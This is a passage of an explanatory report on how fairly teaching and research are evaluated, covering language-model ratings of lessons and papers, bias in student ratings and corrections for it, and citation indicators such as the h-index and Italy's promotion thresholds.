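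Removing the bias would make the model agree slightly less with its human raters, so a developer who chooses the model with the highest agreement has a small incentive to keep the bias. To find it, an audit has to compare scores between groups using evidence other than the raters' judgement.

### Newer general models

General language models have improved since 2023, but studies published in 2026 conflict on how well they rate lessons. In Hong Kong, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026, *I Code or AI Code*) gave GPT-5 the manual for a widely used rubric and transcripts of 16 kindergarten sessions with their human scores. The model then rated transcripts of 71 other sessions. The correlation between its ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.03 for productive use of class time to 0.44 for classroom warmth.

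The same ratings met the rubric's accepted standard for weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa was 0.68. This is compatible with the correlations because the kappa covers all ten items of the rubric together. Nearly every class scored close to 7 for the absence of hostility, while the average for developing concepts was about 2.4. A rater who knows that some items usually score high and others low will agree fairly well with the experts without being able to tell a good teacher from a poor one. The correlations are therefore the better guide for comparing teachers.

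The model also rated emotional support 0.8 points lower than the humans did on the seven-point scale, and instructional support 0.3 points higher. If a school kept a cut-off designed for human ratings, a teacher could fall below it only because the model had replaced a human rater.

These conditions favoured the model. People made the transcripts, and the researchers chose videos with clear speech, mostly from classrooms with only one teacher. This selection left out more than 80 percent of the recordings.

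In *Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026), a study in Chile, Carolina Melo, Matías Recabarren and Javiera de la Maza compared 8,618 ratings from eight language models with the agreed ratings of certified experts on the World Bank's Teach rubric. Each model rated every item of a lesson ten times. The scores often varied between runs, and no model was highly reliable on all items. The models' agreement with the experts was moderate at best.

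The most consistent models were not necessarily the most accurate, so averaging ten runs could give a district a stable score that is still wrong. The models also tended to rely on what people said outright and miss evidence that depended on context. The thousands of ratings cover only 12 lesson videos, so they can show how erratic the models are but not how well they would rank a large group of teachers.

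Results from Peru were much better. Lopez, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Scaling Up Classroom Observation With Large Language Models*, tested versions of Google's Gemini on 199 transcripts of primary-school lessons, also with the Teach rubric. They applied the certification standard for human observers, which counts a score as correct if it is within one point of the reference score. The best setup passed in 92.9 percent of simulated exams.

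A detailed rubric and information about how often each score normally occurs helped the model most. With a minimal rubric, the model almost never passed. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

The difference between Chile and Peru may be due as much to the tests as to the models. The Peruvian test compared scores with those of a single field observer instead of a group of experts, and its rule allows an error of one point. Knowing the usual scores also helps a rater pass. If 95 percent of lessons earn a 2, 3 or 4 on some item, a rater who always writes 3 will be within a point 95 percent of the time without watching anything. The Peruvian model may have done much better than that, but the pass rate alone can't show whether it did. The same is true of human observers, which is a reason to doubt the certification rule as well as the model.

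All three studies used weaker models than those now available, so their results may understate what is possible now. But even a stronger model can't detect a gesture or a puzzled face from a transcript.

### Video and university lectures

Models that also use audio and video can recover some of what transcripts leave out. In *Validating automated assessments of teaching effectiveness*, researchers trained models on text, audio and video to score 18 aspects of teaching. The models were more accurate than human raters on 11 of them, although the researchers still had to measure accuracy against human ratings.

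The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that two trained reviewers also judged the machine's scores slightly more plausible, on average, than the human ones. They preferred the human scores on classroom management, such as how well a teacher handled disruptions. Some of the machine's scores were associated with higher mathematics achievement among pupils, others were associated with lower achievement, and many showed no relation.

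Machine ratings of university lectures may also depend on the style of teaching. In research presented at a 2026 information-systems conference, a model scored 118 lecture videos from eight courses using transcripts and still images. Its scores were fairly consistent, but about half a point lower on a five-point scale than students' ratings of the courses. The gap was much larger in interactive, lab-based courses than in more structured ones. It also changed when the same lecturer taught both kinds, so the lecturer's personality can't explain it.

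A model may well miss good teaching when a lecturer walks around helping students at their computers. If a university used such scores for promotion, its lecturers would have a reason to go back to talking from the front of the room. But student ratings are a questionable standard, and the students may have been too generous to the interactive courses. The model and the students still gave the same lecturers the highest and lowest ratings, so the risk of unfairness is greatest when a university compares lecturers who teach in different ways or sets one cut-off for all of them.

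### Feedback and employment decisions

The people who build and test these systems mostly recommend them for feedback. Lopez and colleagues want education ministries to use theirs to give teachers more frequent advice at a lower cost. The Chilean university behind the eight-model comparison has also developed an observation tool. *Validating AI-Generated Classroom Observations* (2026), a proof-of-concept study, describes the tool as a source of formative feedback, meaning advice that helps a teacher improve. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the researchers who trained models on video consider use in real classrooms "a distant goal".

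Fong and colleagues advise against high-stakes use of a language model but suggest that one could do preliminary screening. Screening can still harm teachers. If it determines which of them get extra visits from an inspector, the model's errors and biases affect who comes under suspicion, even though a human gives the final rating.

A human and a machine could also share the work. Hardy estimated that if a principal observed part of two lessons and a group of encoders rated both in full, their combined ratings could be as dependable as those of two principals who each observed five lessons. That would save 80 percent of the human time. Adding the 2023 ChatGPT ratings would have made the human ratings worse. These are calculations from existing data, and they assume that the principal rates the lessons independently. In practice, she might see the machine's score first and adjust hers to match,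 in which case her rating would add very little.

Hardy says that schools should not yet use even the encoders, with or without a human check. He trained them only on fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from four districts, using transcripts typed by people. His studies did not test uses such as rating a drama teacher from an automatic transcript.

Errors matter less in feedback than in employment decisions. A teacher knows what happened in her lesson and can ignore a silly comment about her questioning. But a wrongly low rating can count against her in a tenure decision, and the committee reading it didn't see the lesson.

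## What do student ratings of lecturers measure, and can their bias be corrected?

Student ratings mostly measure how satisfied students are with a course, which is a poor guide to how much they have learned. Universities can correct part of the unfairness by using past ratings to identify students who rate everyone harshly and adjusting the scores of lecturers who happen to get them. But they cannot calculate how much students as a whole underrate women, because that would require knowing how well men and women actually teach.

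Universities usually run student evaluations of teaching in the last weeks of a course, before final grades. Students often rate the lecturer on a scale of 1 to 5, and the university usually compares the lecturer's average with the department's. The main argument for using this average in promotion decisions is that students attended the classes and know whether they learned anything. To test that argument, researchers need a separate measure of learning.

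### Do students learn more from lecturers they rate highly?

The US Air Force Academy is unusually well suited to such a test because it assigns students at random to sections of its compulsory courses. All sections of a course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams. In mathematics, each professor marks one exam question for every student. A calculus professor therefore can't attract better students or mark her own students more generously.

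Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the Academy's records to calculate two value-added scores for each professor of introductory calculus. One measured how well the professor's students did in that course, and the other how well the same students did later in compulsory mathematics, science and engineering courses that build on it.

Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in the introductory course (a rank correlation of 0.36) and lower ratings to professors whose classes did well in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best student ratings. Less experienced lecturers without doctorates tended to get better results in the introductory course, while senior professors got better results in the later courses. Carrell and West suspect that some professors teach closely to the exam,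 which they see in advance, while others teach the subject more broadly.

The differences behind this result are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations, in the introductory course or in later ones. The negative link between ratings and later results appeared on all six questionnaire items that Carrell and West report, but it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level on only three. The result also comes from one subject at one military academy. Even so, it is a good reason not to treat high ratings, or even high marks at the end of a course, as proof of lasting learning.

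Most other evidence comes from large courses in which different lecturers teach parallel sections and all students take the same exam. Researchers check whether sections with higher ratings also have better exam results. In 1981 Peter Cohen reviewed such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which defenders of student ratings cited for decades.

*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) collected 97 of these studies and traced the high figure to the smallest ones. Many studies compared ten sections or fewer. With only five sections, a correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to count as statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to be ones that found a high correlation by chance. One study with five sections reported 0.89, while the largest, with 190 sections, found 0.04.

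| Studies included | Average correlation | After correcting for small-study effects |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' earlier ability or knowledge | 0.16 | −0.06 |

A section's exam average depends heavily on which students happen to be in it, so Uttl and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that students do not learn more from highly rated professors. At the Air Force Academy, professors' effects had a standard deviation of about 0.05, but with 20 students in a section, chance alone moves the average by about 0.22 (1 / √20). If lecturers' effects vary as little elsewhere, even ratings that tracked them perfectly would correlate with exam averages at only about 0.23.

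A measured correlation of 0.12 could therefore reflect a moderate link between ratings and teaching. The better-controlled studies make such a link less likely. Their 95 percent confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.07, which by the same arithmetic implies a true correlation of at most about 0.3. At that strength, ratings would account for less than a tenth of the differences in learning between lecturers.

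Other influences on ratings are easier to find. Uttl and colleagues report that a student's interest in the subject before the course is one of the strongest predictors of the rating. In their survey of 340 students, fewer than ten were very interested in taking any statistics course, while nearly half were very interested in abnormal psychology. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025) report in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage* that at the University of Girona in Spain, ratings in the lowest-rated degrees, such as architecture and economics, are about half a standard deviation below those in the highest-rated, such as medicine and philosophy. Some of the gap may reflect better teaching, but a university that compares a statistics lecturer with the campus average is probably penalising her for her subject.

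Concerns of this kind led an arbitrator in Canada to bar Ryerson University in 2018 from using average ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure decisions.

### The experiment with switched names

In an online course, researchers can change a lecturer's apparent sex without changing the teaching, which they can't do in a classroom. MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt (2015) did this in *What's in a Name*, using a five-week summer course at a university in North Carolina. The professor randomly divided 72 students into six discussion groups and taught two of them. Two assistants, a man and a woman, each taught one group under their own name and one under the other's. Both assistants posted comments and returned work at the same times and marked to the same rubric.

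The 43 students in the assistants' groups gave tutors presented as male an average rating of 4.24 out of 5, and tutors presented as female 3.70. The gap was widest for promptness, at 4.35 against 3.55, although both tutors returned work on the same schedule. The tutors' actual sex made no significant difference to the ratings.

This became one of the best-known pieces of evidence of gender bias in student ratings, but each group had only 8 to 12 students. Uttl and Violo (2021), in *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers*, found that three students, all of whom believed their tutor was a woman, had given the lowest mark on all or nearly all items. Without those three, no item differed significantly by the tutor's supposed sex, and the average gap shrank from 0.54 to about 0.13.

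Excluding those students is also questionable, because if bias leads some students to give a woman the lowest possible marks, removing those marks removes the bias from the data. But if three unhappy students were assigned at random among the 43, all three would end up in the "female" groups about 9 percent of the time, so chance is a realistic explanation.

The overall result was uncertain even with everyone included. The means and standard deviations that MacNell and colleagues published imply a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 percent of the time. Uttl and Violo say that MacNell and colleagues' own test gave 0.128, but they seem to have misread the table, where 0.128 is the share of variation explained. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, Boring, Ottoboni and Stark analysed the same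 data with a method that makes fewer assumptions and got a p-value of 0.12, but still read the data as evidence of bias.

The experiment is therefore suggestive at best, and because it had only one male and one female tutor, it could not show how students treat lecturers in general. In a later experiment, a single teaching assistant appeared as a woman in one section and as a man in another. In *Gender bias in student evaluation of teaching or a mirage?*, Uttl and Violo (2021) also criticise that experiment's small sample.

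The data show that an average rating from a small class can be unreliable. The female tutor averaged 4.31 in the group that thought she was a man and 3.73 in the group of eight that knew she was a woman. Without two of those eight students, her average in that group would have been 4.49.

### Why studies of gender bias disagree

Other researchers have compared real lecturers whose students did not choose them. The economist Anne Boring (2017) used final exams as a separate measure of learning and, according to *Exploring Bias in Student Evaluations*, found that women received lower ratings although they taught as effectively as men. Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz (2019) also studied randomly assigned students and found lower ratings for women. Both studies are better evidence than the switched names because they involve ordinary teaching.

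*Rethinking Bias in Student Evaluations at the Intersection of Gender and STEM* (2026), presented in April at the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting, examines five years of ratings from a large, diverse research university. It reports statistically significant but negligible differences between the ratings of male and female lecturers. The researchers had expected women to be rated lower, especially in science and engineering. The size of the differences matters more than their statistical significance, because even a trivial difference can be significant in a dataset that large.

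These findings can all be correct, because "bias" can mean several things. Ayllón and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Same behaviour, different rating.** Students rate a man and a woman differently although both do exactly the same things. Switched names test for this.
- **Same results, different rating.** A man and a woman may teach differently but achieve the same results, and students still prefer one of them. Random assignment can detect this if the researchers know, or are willing to assume, that the results are equal.
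- **Different but equally valuable results.** One lecturer's students might do better in exams while another's become more persistent. If students reward only the first kind of success, and it is more common among men, women lose out.

Students could respond the same way to identical e-mails from male and female lecturers but rate women lower for a classroom style that works just as well as men's. An online experiment using those e-mails would then find no bias, while a study of classroom teaching with random assignment would find some.

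The other reason for the disagreement is that students usually choose their courses, and those who dislike being taught by women can avoid it. Ayllón and colleagues surveyed 359 American undergraduates and found that those with more sexist attitudes took fewer courses from women, even among students of the same sex and major. Women lecturers therefore face less prejudice, on average, than they would if universities assigned students at random.

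Girona's records contain 263,460 evaluations by 15,862 students between 2015 and 2022. The table shows how female lecturers' average ratings compare with male lecturers' as the researchers adjust for more differences between the two groups.

| Differences allowed for | Women's ratings relative to men's, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | +0.015 |
| Lecturer's age and rank | −0.011 |
| Also field and type of course | −0.013 |
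| Also students' sex, age and degree | −0.042 |
| Also students' final grades | −0.046 |

Female lecturers' average ratings are slightly higher than men's before adjustment and slightly lower after it. Most of the change comes from adjusting for who their students are, because female students give female lecturers higher ratings than male students do and take more courses taught by women. A university that looks only at the raw averages would conclude that women are not at a disadvantage.

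The final gap is still small, at roughly 0.04 points on the five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.09 standard deviations to almost zero. The gap in the 2026 study might also have widened if the researchers had adjusted for student characteristics, but nothing suggests that it would have become large. Variation among students is the more serious problem at Girona, because it can badly hurt one lecturer while barely changing the average for all women.

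### Correcting for the students a lecturer gets

Ayllón and colleagues use these differences between students to correct the ratings. They start from the fact that each student rates many lecturers and each lecturer has many students. In outline:

rating = lecturer's effect + student's generosity + everything else

A student is generous if she gives higher marks than other students give to the same lecturers. The researchers estimate this separately for the men and the women each student has rated, and subtract:

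student's bias = generosity towards men − generosity towards women

Suppose a student's marks for male lecturers are 0.2 above what other students give the same men, and his marks for female lecturers are 0.3 below what others give the same women. His generosity is 0.2 towards men and −0.3 towards women, so his bias is 0.5. This method compares him only with other students, so if every student at the university marked women down by half a point, it would measure everyone's bias as zero.

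Next, the researchers separate real differences between students from noise, because a student who has rated only three women can look prejudiced after one bad course. They randomly split the lecturers into two halves and estimate each student's generosity and bias separately in each half. Luck in one half should not recur in the other, so whatever the two estimates have in common is real.

| | Standard deviation of raw estimates | Standard deviation of real differences | Share of variation that is real |
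|---|---|---|---|
| Overall generosity | 0.462 | 0.340 | 54% |
| Bias | 0.609 | 0.207 | 12% |

Students clearly differ in both respects. But if a university used the raw figures to list its most biased students, most of them would be on the list by chance.

The researchers therefore shrink the estimates, much as value-added models shrink the scores of teachers with small classes. They check how well students' earlier ratings predicted those they gave in a later year, and weight each student's past ratings accordingly. They then test the predictions on ratings from a further year that they had set aside. The slope of the actual ratings against the predicted ones is 1 if the predictions were right on average and 0 if they were useless.

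| Year predicted | Slope for generosity | Slope for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.09 | −0.02 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| 2020 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| 2021 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Past ratings predict generosity well but predict bias erratically. The pattern was similar at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, where the slope for bias was 0.46 in one semester and 0.98 in the next.

In the last step, the researchers subtract the average predicted generosity of a lecturer's students from her rating. For a woman, they use the students' generosity towards women:

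adjusted rating = raw rating − students' average generosity towards women

If a lecturer has a raw rating of 3.8 and her students typically rate women 0.2 points lower than other students in the field do, her adjusted rating is 4.0.

How generously students rate can matter a great deal to an individual lecturer. Among Girona's women lecturers, 29.4 percent of those with the least generous quarter of students had overall ratings in the bottom quarter, compared with 17.3 percent of those with the most generous students. After the correction, the two groups' ratings were indistinguishable.

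The method mostly corrects for students who rate lecturers harshly in general, rather than for sexism. The researchers' figures imply a correlation of about 0.83 between how generously a student rates men and how generously the same student rates women, so a student who is hard on women is usually hard on men too. Male lecturers with harsh students need the correction as much as women do. Ayllón and colleagues note that the way students sort into courses disadvantages women in some courses and men in others.

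### What the correction leaves in place

The method cannot show whether students on average underrate women, because hardly any lecturers change sex, so the same person is almost never rated as both a man and a woman. To put men and women on one scale, Ayllón and colleagues set the two groups' adjusted averages equal within each field. They support this with evidence from the Air Force Academy, where students of male and female instructors performed equally well on average. Equal averages are a reasonable starting assumption, but if the women in a department really are better teachers, the adjustment wrongly removes that difference from their scores.

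It also requires the university to link each student's answers across courses. This is impossible if the questionnaires are truly anonymous, and students who learn that the university tracks their ratings may become less candid.

A lecturer would find the adjusted figure very hard to check, since it depends on thousands of ratings that her students gave to other people. Ayllón and colleagues accept that full correction sacrifices transparency. As an alternative, they suggest alerting administrators to courses in which a woman is likely to be at a disadvantage, for example because the class is mostly male. This is easier to explain and doesn't depend on the unreliable estimates of individual bias, but each committee would have to decide how much to allow for the disadvantage.

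Most importantly, ratings adjusted for how generously students rate still measure satisfaction. The Air Force Academy assigns students at random, so its professors already teach the comparable groups of students that the adjustment tries to recreate. Yet the calculus professors who best prepared students for later courses tended to get lower ratings, and adjusting for generosity would not have helped them.

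### Adjusting for the lecturer's sex, age and nationality

A simpler correction uses facts about the lecturer. In 2026 Yashar Bashirzadeh, Luc Meunier and Robert Mai launched an online "set bias corrector" ("set" stands for student evaluation of teaching). They built it using more than 377,000 student–professor pairings collected at business schools over more than a decade, according to Times Higher Education's *New online tool seeks to correct biases in student evaluations* (2026). A lecturer enters details such as age and sex, and the tool estimates what their score would have been without the associated bias.

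In the data behind the tool, young women get lower ratings than young men. Women's ratings rise towards mid-career and then fall, while men's typically fall with age. Professors whose cultural background is further from their students' get higher ratings.

Bashirzadeh gives the example of a young British woman who teaches British students and scores 3.5 out of 5, and says that a young man teaching a mixed audience might have received 4.2. The example changes both the lecturer's sex and the audience, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.7-point gap comes from bias against women. One of the magazine's readers made the same objection. At Girona, the average difference between comparable men and women was less than a tenth of that gap.

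The tool's treatment of cultural distance is also a problem. Bashirzadeh says culturally distant professors get higher ratings because a diverse faculty enriches the learning experience. If he is right, those professors earned their ratings, and removing that advantage would penalise them for teaching well. Ratings that fall as men get older could likewise reflect prejudice, declining effort or outdated material, and the average pattern isn't enough to tell which.

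An adjustment based on group averages is also wrong for many individuals. A young woman whose students rated her fairly would still receive the full upward adjustment, while an older woman with a hostile class might receive too little. Ayllón and colleagues' method at least uses the past behaviour of the students who filled in the questionnaire, although it too treats men and women separately.

When lecturers compete for the same promotion, raising one person's score has the same effect as lowering everyone else's. A university that used adjusted scores to decide promotions would have to tell some candidates that it had marked them down because of their sex, age or nationality, which is hard to defend when it can't show that their own students favoured them. Lecturers can reasonably use the tool to put their scores in context, and a committee might use it as a warning against reading much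 into small differences, but neither use requires replacing anyone's score.

### Software that reads students' comments

Most questionnaires also invite written comments, and large universities collect far more of them than anyone can read. Researchers have spent years building software to analyse them. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, reviewed 421 studies published since 2015. The most common task, in 300 of the studies, was sentiment analysis, which labels a comment as positive or negative.

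Only 1.9 percent of the studies, or about eight, used a formal measure of fairness, such as a comparison of the software's error rates for different groups. Only 49 had the intended users, such as lecturers, evaluate the results. Language models did much of the review's screening and people checked a sample, so the exact counts may be slightly off, but not by enough to explain the shortage of fairness tests.

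Such tests matter because students' wording can differ by the lecturer's sex. *Exploring Relationships Between Qualitative Student Evaluation Comments and Quantitative Instructor Ratings* (2025) describes earlier research in which students more often called women "helpful" or "kind" and men "passionate" or "engaged". Its Harvard researchers analysed 286,203 comments written over fourteen years at a large American university. They also found that students associated some teaching qualities with men and others with women, but the differences were fairly small, and the same qualities went with high ratings for both.

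A language model that condenses sixty student comments into one paragraph may describe one lecturer as kind and another as passionate about the subject, even though students rated them equally. A promotion committee might well be more impressed by the second description. Correcting the numerical ratings would not change the wording of these summaries.

The Harvard researchers also gave three people and GPT-4o the hundred comments most typical of each of eleven topics and asked for a one-sentence description of each set. The descriptions agreed closely, though the model's were wordier. This shows that a model can identify what a group of similar comments is about, which is easier than summarising mixed opinions of one lecturer, where an omission could affect her career.

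Texas A&M University's College of Engineering, which has about 25,000 students, already uses language models for that harder task. *Teaching at Scale* (Chamberland, Carlisle and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which groups students' comments about a lecturer by topic, summarises each group and then combines these into one summary organised around six questions about teaching. It flags harassing remarks for an administrator and keeps them out of the summary. Charts beside the text show how the lecturer's numerical ratings compare with the department's and how they have changed over time.

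Before the comments reach the model, the system replaces every lecturer's name with the same gender-neutral placeholder, such as "Jordan Taylor". This should keep names that sound female or foreign from affecting the model's output. The replacement does not change what students chose to praise or complain about, and Chamberland and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves other forms of student bias in place. They warn that such a system could flag women and minority lecturers as needing improvement more often than others.

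The college does not let the model make personnel decisions or label anyone "outstanding" or "needs improvement". People are supposed to make those judgments after also considering colleagues' observations, the lecturer's own account and the circumstances of the course. This makes the system less risky than one that turns comments directly into a score. But the college adopted the summaries because its administrators could not read every comment. A complaint that the model misread or exaggerated can still count against the lecturer unless someone checks the original comments before an important decision.

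## Can publication counts, citations or language models judge an academic's research fairly?

No single number can judge an academic's research fairly, including a score from a language model. A paper's citations, adjusted for field and year, have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.5 with experts' ratings of its quality, depending on the subject. Language models' scores also agree only weakly to moderately with experts' ratings. Much of the error cancels out across a department's several hundred papers, but not across the handful that one person submits for promotion. The best argument for using indicators anyway is that committees tend to favour people they know.

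### Two citation scores for one researcher

A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of her papers have at least h citations each.

A field-normalised citation score compares each paper with others of its kind:

score = average of (citations ÷ expected citations)

Expected citations are the world average for papers from the same field and year, so a score of 1 is average. The table shows both calculations for an invented cell biologist with eight papers.

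| Position | Year | Citations | Expected citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2015 | 42 | 28 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2016 | 24 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2017 | 18 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2018 | 12 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2020 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 2021 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2023 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

Her seventh most-cited paper has at least seven citations and her eighth has fewer than eight, so her h-index is 7. The ratios add up to 9.6, so her field-normalised score is 9.6 / 8, or 1.2.

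Suppose a mathematician has the same standing as the cell biologist, but in a field where papers attract a third as many citations. Her papers have 20, 14, 8, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 2 citations, and her h-index is 4. Her expected citations are also a third as high, so her ratios are the same as the cell biologist's and her score is also 1.2. Normalisation removes this unfairness completely, provided the database puts her papers in the right field. If it filed the cell biologist's 2017 paper under mathematics, its ratio would rise from 0.9 to 2.7.

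A career break is harder to correct for. If the cell biologist had spent 2016 to 2018 caring for a child instead of writing her three papers from those years, her h-index would be 5.

| | h-index | Field-normalised score | Sum of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biologist | 7 | 1.20 | 9.6 |
| Mathematician of the same standing | 4 | 1.20 | 9.6 |
| Cell biologist after a three-year break | 5 | 1.38 | 6.9 |

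Her average rises, because the papers she didn't write were ordinary ones. But the average ignores how much she has produced, and a committee that also cares about quantity will see a total 28 percent lower. The remedy is to divide by the years she worked. Over the twelve years from 2014 to 2025, the break lowers her h-index per year from 0.58 to 0.42, but leaving out the three years away brings it back up to 0.56. Citation databases don't record parental leave, so somebody has to ask her about it.

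Neither score divides credit among co-authors. Someone who contributed one figure to a paper with forty authors gets the same citations as the person who designed the study. A single highly cited paper can also raise the average a lot. If the cell biologist's first paper had 600 citations instead of 60, her average score would be 3.45, but her h-index would still be 7.

### Do citations reflect quality?

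The UK offers the best test of these measures because it pays academics to read and grade research on a large scale. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade papers and other work from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world-leading). The results inform about £2 billion of public funding a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team running the next round.

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and several colleagues had temporary access to the confidential provisional scores of individual articles from the 2021 round. In a 2023 study of 87,739 articles, they found that field-normalised citations correlated positively with the experts' scores in every subject, with correlations ranging from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. No field had a citation level above which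 every article was excellent.

Expert panels make mistakes too, so these correlations probably understate how well citations track quality. But a committee has to read a little-cited paper to know whether it is weak or ahead of its time.

### Italy's thresholds

Italy's national qualification for professors used citation scores more harshly. In the first round, in 2012, candidates in the sciences were expected to beat the median on at least two of three indicators: articles, citations and h-index. The medians were those of professors in the same field who already held the rank the candidate wanted. The ministry adjusted citations and h-index for the years since the candidate's first publication. By definition, about half of the existing professors fell below the median on any one indicator.

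Comparing candidates within their own field dealt with the mathematician's problem. In much of the humanities and social sciences, where citation databases are incomplete, the ministry counted books, articles and papers in approved journals instead. From 2016 it set fixed thresholds and counted work over fixed periods. For a full professorship, these were the last ten years for articles and the last fifteen for citations and the h-index.

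The rule made it very easy for academics to gain from citing themselves. The invented cell biologist has an h-index of 7, and her eighth paper has six citations. If her field's threshold were 8, she could reach it by citing that paper in her next two articles.

Several teams have checked whether Italian researchers responded this way. Giovanni Abramo, Ciriaco D'Angelo and Leonardo Grilli (2021) followed more than 15,000 professors, adjusting for how many papers each had available to cite, how many co-authors they had and how specialised they were. Self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5 percent after the qualification began, and the size of the rise depended on how much a professor stood to gain. Marco Seeber and colleagues (2019) also found the increase concentrated among those with most to gain, which a general change in habits would not easily explain.

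Silvio Peroni and colleagues (2020) reached a more cautious conclusion. They extracted about 1.4 million citations from articles by candidates in the 2012 round and found a convincing link between the new rules and extra self-citation in 10 of 24 disciplines. Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich (2019) measured the share of Italy's citations that came from within Italy, which would also include citations between colleagues who agree to cite one another. That share rose after 2011 in a way that other large research countries did not match.

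The average effect is modest. If a tenth of a professor's citations were self-citations beforehand, a rise of 9.5 percent takes the share to about 11 percent, which hardly changes a national ranking. But when promotion depends on a threshold, small differences can decide careers, and a candidate who had scruples about citing herself could miss a professorship by one or two citations.

### Academic Analytics at Rutgers

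Candidates in Italy knew what the ministry was counting, but most professors at Rutgers University in New Jersey had no access to what a commercial database held about them. In 2013, Rutgers signed a four-year contract worth $492,500 with Academic Analytics, an American company that sells universities profiles of their staff covering articles, citations, books, grants and awards.

In December 2015, the faculty of Rutgers's School of Arts and Sciences voted to ask the university not to use the company's data in tenure and promotion decisions, and to show each professor her own profile. The union complained about errors in the profiles and about what they left out, above all teaching and service to the university. Georgetown University ended its subscription the following year. Its provost, the survey statistician Robert Groves, had compared the company's data with the university's records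 and found the coverage of its professors' work far from perfect. He added that even complete data would be more useful in some fields than in others.

Small database errors can change a researcher's score. If a database overlooked any two of the cell biologist's seven most cited papers, her h-index would fall from 7 to 6. If it merged her record with a namesake's, the score might double. Such errors matter less to a dean comparing whole departments, because they partly cancel out. But a database that covers books badly will put every history department at a disadvantage.

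The Rutgers dispute was about what the university might do with the profiles, so it isn't evidence of how many careers they affected. The lasting issue is access, because a professor is the person most likely to notice that an article is missing from her profile, but only if she can see it. European data-protection law gives academics some right to inspect and correct such records, whereas the Rutgers professors had to vote to ask for that right.

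### Women's citations and credit for joint work

Junming Huang and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the careers of more than 1.5 million scientists who stopped publishing between 1955 and 2010. Men had published 13.2 papers on average and women 9.6, and the gap in citations was about 30 percent. Men and women published at almost the same yearly rate, about 1.3 papers, and women's shorter publishing careers explained much of the difference in totals. An h-index or a career count therefore depends on how long a woman stayed in science as well as how good her work was. Dividing by active years removes much of the gap.

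In 1.5 million papers from JSTOR, Molly King and colleagues (2017) found that men also cited their own work 56 percent more often than women did, and 70 percent more in the last two decades of the data. Later work by Shubhanshu Mishra and colleagues (2018) suggests that this is mostly because men had more earlier papers to cite, and that equally productive women cite themselves about as often. The extra citations still count towards an h-index.

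Joint papers raise a different problem, because someone has to decide how much credit each coauthor deserves. The economist Heather Sarsons collected the CVs of economists who had come up for tenure at leading American universities. In a 2015 version of the study, each additional joint paper was associated with an 8 percent increase in a man's chance of tenure but only a 2 percent increase in a woman's. Solo papers helped men and women about equally. Sarsons and colleagues published fuller results in 2021, including experiments in which people gave women less credit than men for joint work.

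That bias came from the committees rather than the counts. A formula that gives every author full credit would have treated those women better than their colleagues did. But a formula can't credit researchers whose teams left them off the paper. Matthew Ross and colleagues (2022) used administrative records from American research teams to see who had worked on each project, and found that women were 13 percent less likely than men to be named as authors on the resulting articles.

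### Language models that grade papers

Language models rate papers from their text, so evaluators don't have to wait years for citations. Researchers usually give ChatGPT the REF's published criteria (originality, significance and rigour) with a paper's title and abstract, and ask for a grade on the 1* to 4* scale. Thelwall first tried this on 51 of his own articles, which he had also graded himself. In a follow-up, ChatGPT's average grade over 30 runs correlated at 0.67 with his. That was promising, but it measured agreement with only one researcher's grades of his own work in one field.

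Larger tests are difficult because the REF destroys the grades of individual articles and publishes only departmental results. Researchers usually give every article the average grade of its department instead. Thelwall and Abdullah Yaghi did this with up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 subject areas. The correlation between these averages and ChatGPT's grades was 0.78 in psychology and neuroscience, 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) summarises the evidence since then as weak to moderate agreement with experts, depending on the field, and only with careful prompting.

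Language models' grades are nearly useless as absolute scores. Models tend to give most papers similar marks, as *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) explains, so researchers look only at how a model ranks them. A university would be wrong to treat a 3* from ChatGPT as equivalent to a 3* from a REF panel.

ChatGPT's judgements of research quality agree more closely with experts' when it is given only an article's title and abstract than when it is given the full text, according to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025). An abstract gives the authors' view of why the work matters, but seldom enough detail to check its rigour. A model that does best without the methods section is probably picking up signs that usually accompany good research rather than checking the research itself.

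### Ranking a department and judging a person

Those signs may be enough to rank departments. Suppose that experts' grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, that a model's scores correlate with them at 0.5, and that its errors are independent from paper to paper. Once the model's scores are on the experts' scale, the typical error in an average of n papers is:

error = 0.7 × √(1 − 0.5²) / (0.5 × √n)

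For a single paper this is 1.2 stars, which on a four-point scale is enormous.

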